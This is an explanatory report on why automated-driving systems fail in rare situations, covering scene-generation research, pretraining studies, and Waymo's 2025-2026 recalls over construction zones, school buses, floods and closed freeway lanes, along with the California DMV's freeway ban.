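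*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a survey of models that predict or generate driving scenes, warns that better-looking output does not necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving. Generated scenes also tend to drift from reality as they get longer. A planner learns little from a picture of a new hazard unless someone also supplies the right response.

Generated scenes are most useful when a developer already knows what is missing. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a process that identifies the gap first. A search tool, Meteor, finds a failure in recorded driving, proposes a cause, and looks for similar scenes to test that explanation. In the published example, the driving system overlooks small, low obstacles that blend into the road. A second tool, Genario, then creates variations with obstacles of other shapes, in other positions,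 and in rain, snow, glare or darkness.

This process starts from a known weakness, so it avoids generating thousands of scenes that the model already handles. But Meteor can find only failures that appear in the recordings, and Mobileye says the tool skips events too unusual to recur. In this account, Mobileye does not report how many failures the process has fixed or whether the fixes caused new ones.

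### What internet pretraining adds

Sofas, deer and overturned lorries are rare in driving data but common in internet photographs, often with captions. A network trained to match pictures with text tends to represent similar things with similar internal values. If a driving model builds on this network and learns to steer around boxes and barrels, it may also steer around a sofa, because the planning part of the model receives similar values for all three. Vision-language-action models take this approach furthest by training such a network itself on demonstrations, so that it outputs a path as well as words.

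The clearest way to measure the benefit of pretraining is to train the same model with and without it. *VLM4VLA* (2026) did this for robot arms, using three vision-language models. On one benchmark, the models completed an average of 3.5 to 4.1 tasks in a row with pretraining and 1.1 to 1.8 without it. On a second, their success rates were 47% to 55% with pretraining and 14% to 18% without it. The difference may be smaller in driving, because networks with billions of parameters need a lot of data, and driving recordings are plentiful while robot datasets are small.

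Comparable evidence from driving is scarce. Frozen general features helped a great deal in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) reports that its model planned worse without pretraining, and also when the vision-language network was frozen and could not adapt to driving. The two studies' results could both hold if freezing preserves general features that matter in unfamiliar conditions, while adapting them helps on roads that resemble the training data, but neither study tested this explanation.

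Pretraining on driving data also has a measurable effect, but it adds a different kind of breadth from internet photographs, which don't record what a driver did and what happened next. *DriveVLA-W0* was trained to predict how driving video continues before it was trained to plan. It scored 85.6 on NAVSIM when the video came with the car's own actions and 84.1 when it didn't.

Holtz and colleagues' results show how much this record still matters. Two versions of their model used the same pretrained image network, and the one trained on more CARLA routes had a success rate 17 points higher. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model, yet its success rate fell by almost a third on Fail2Drive's altered routes. On Bench2Drive, it scored 85.1 with one front camera. Nguyen and colleagues' model scored 91.6 with a much smaller image network, cameras on all sides and demonstrations designed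 for a student. The wider view accounts for some of that lead. CARLA also has few kinds of object, so a model that can recognize thousands gains little advantage there.

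## What do robotaxi failures on public roads show about rare cases?

In 2026, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed, and did so again after software updates meant to prevent it. Waymo also reports far fewer crashes than human drivers have. Both can be true because closures make up little of a robotaxi's driving and a car can enter a closed lane without hitting anything. It is unclear whether narrow training data caused the failures. Waymo does not mention training data in its recall filings on construction zones, floods and school buses, and it traces the school bus fault to a software change.

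### Construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco

Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the recall filings it publishes contain the manufacturer's own account of the defect. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, and when it recalls them, it usually updates their software or limits where they drive.

Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

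On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it. Waymo then halted freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo wrote that its cars might enter a construction zone at speed because they failed to recognize it, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software was meant to correct both faults and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

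All the cars had the new software by 29 June. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report the return of freeway rides until 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

### More closed lanes and a police traffic break

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's next filing reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

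The best-known incident involved three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which would fit the three cars in the filing. The date matters because the cars would not have had the new software on 5 November but probably would have by 9 November.

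The day after the Route 101 incident, which Potter dates to 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, for example while someone clears debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

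California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, in an order made public on 17 November. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into construction zones with workers present. It noted that the entries had continued despite Waymo's corrective measures after the May incidents.

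Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Service on ordinary streets continued.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not always stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. Waymo had already corrected the second fault with a software update. It still had no final fix for closed lanes on 30 November and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

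### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admitted that some of its cars had stopped or begun to stop for such a bus, then driven on too soon.

According to the filing, the fault involved a feature that stops Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to make room. The feature was older, but Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

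Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. School districts counted more incidents, including 20 in Austin and at least six in Atlanta, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, but some may have had other causes. In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation, for instance, a car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus.

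The incidents could also have caused serious harm. GovTech quotes a letter about a Waymo car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to the letter, Waymo's software updates were not working as intended. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025.

### A flooded road and a collision in San Francisco

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping. This problem is similar to that of the simulated car that correctly detected a blocked road but planned to continue at full speed.

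In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, failed after an even rarer sequence of events. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, which is often sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise has lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, so the car's behaviour was not the only reason for the loss.

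### What the filings give as the cause

Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in its NHTSA filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. Any explanation appears in the description of the defect instead. The table's wording for the November recall on closed lanes comes from Wilkins, who quotes it and links to the filing.

| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's explanation | First remedy |
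|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Drove on before the bus withdrew its stop arm | A new way of predicting other road users' intentions | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | None | Limits on roads and weather |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Entered at speed | Failure to recognize the zone, wrong priorities, or both | Software update and better tracking of closures |
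| Closed lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Failure to recognize and avoid closed lanes | No driverless freeway trips |

The school-bus case is the clearest evidence that missing data does not explain every such failure. If the cars handled these stops correctly before August 2025, they already had the ability, and a software change disrupted it. Narrow data could still have contributed if the new prediction method was a learned model trained on too few examples of cars waiting for school buses, but the filing contains no evidence of this.

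In the flood case, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. More pictures of flooded roads might not have helped, though demonstrations of drivers stopping at deep water might have. Or the response may have come from a threshold that engineers set by hand, in which case no training data would have changed it.

The first remedies for flooded roads and closed lanes restricted where the cars could drive rather than improving how they drove. Such limits can make up for a gap in training data as effectively as collecting more data. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, whereas collecting enough recordings of flooded roads could take years.

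### Is narrow data behind the freeway failures?

Narrow training data is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the freeway failures. Closures are a small part of freeway driving, and they differ from site to site. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at closed ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove through gaps between cones. A model could learn to respond to one of these layouts and still fail at the other, even though both count as construction zones.

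The problem's return in October also fits this hypothesis. If Waymo's engineers based the June update mainly on the spring incidents, it may have worked at closures like those and failed at ones that looked different.

Other explanations fit the same events. A car that recognizes the cones may still drive between them if its software treats another hazard as more urgent, and Waymo named wrong priorities as a possible cause. The cars may also have lacked up-to-date information about planned closures, which a better map could supply without retraining. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recalls also covered the sixth, so the June recall may not have covered some of the cars that failed in the autumn.

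The remedies also do not show whether narrow training data caused the failures. Waymo wrote that the June software improved the recognition of construction zones, but engineers can make that improvement with more training examples, a larger network, a new rule or a lower threshold for caution.

Waymo certainly knew about this kind of scene, since the long-tail dataset it published for researchers in 2025 already contained construction zones and closures. Evidently, having examples of a category does not guarantee reliable behaviour. But the robotaxis may have trained on different data, so we can't tell from the research dataset how many freeway closures, or what kinds, their training data included.

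Waymo could test the hypothesis by counting the training examples of each closure layout and comparing those counts with how often its cars handled that layout correctly. Narrow data would be the likely cause if most failures involved layouts with few examples, and if adding examples without changing anything else removed those failures. The filings don't include the number of training examples or the success rate for each layout.

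The same doubt applies to the traffic break. Hogan attributes the car's behaviour to driving software's difficulty with novel situations, but this is a journalist's interpretation, not a finding by Waymo or the DMV. Passing a slow vehicle is normal on a freeway, so the car may have applied a familiar response in the wrong place. It may also have recognized the police cars but misjudged what the officers wanted.

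### A good average and repeated failures

Waymo responds to such criticism by pointing to its crash record. According to Potter, the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. After the school-bus incidents, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that Waymo had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. The company called the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and described its recalls as standard steps in improving its technology.

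Even if these figures are exactly right, the cars could be worse than human drivers in construction zones. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, one of them in a construction zone. If robotaxis had 98% fewer crashes everywhere else but three times as many in construction zones, they would have 99 × 0.02 + 1 × 3 = 4.98 crashes over the same distance, or 95% fewer than the human drivers. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars actually crash more often in construction zones.

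A crash rate also leaves out failures that end without a crash. Rivers reports that none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they had no effect on Waymo's crash figures. But 11 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a 20% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries. The real uncertainty is larger, because cars that enter the same closure on the same day face much the same risk.

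The failure rate depends just as much on the choice of denominator. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so its cars would have made almost 3 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, or about one closed-lane entry per 260,000 trips. But most of those trips never came near a freeway closure. If the cars met 10,000 closures, they failed at about 0.1% of them, and if they met 100, they failed at 11%. The reports don't give the number of closures, so we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

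The incidents also came in groups, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes the next driver more likely to do so only if that driver follows the first, but robotaxis with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same site. A fault that barely affects the fleet's average performance can therefore put several cars among the same road workers in one night.

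*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV will not lift the freeway restriction until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their approved range of operation. A lower overall crash rate would not meet that requirement.
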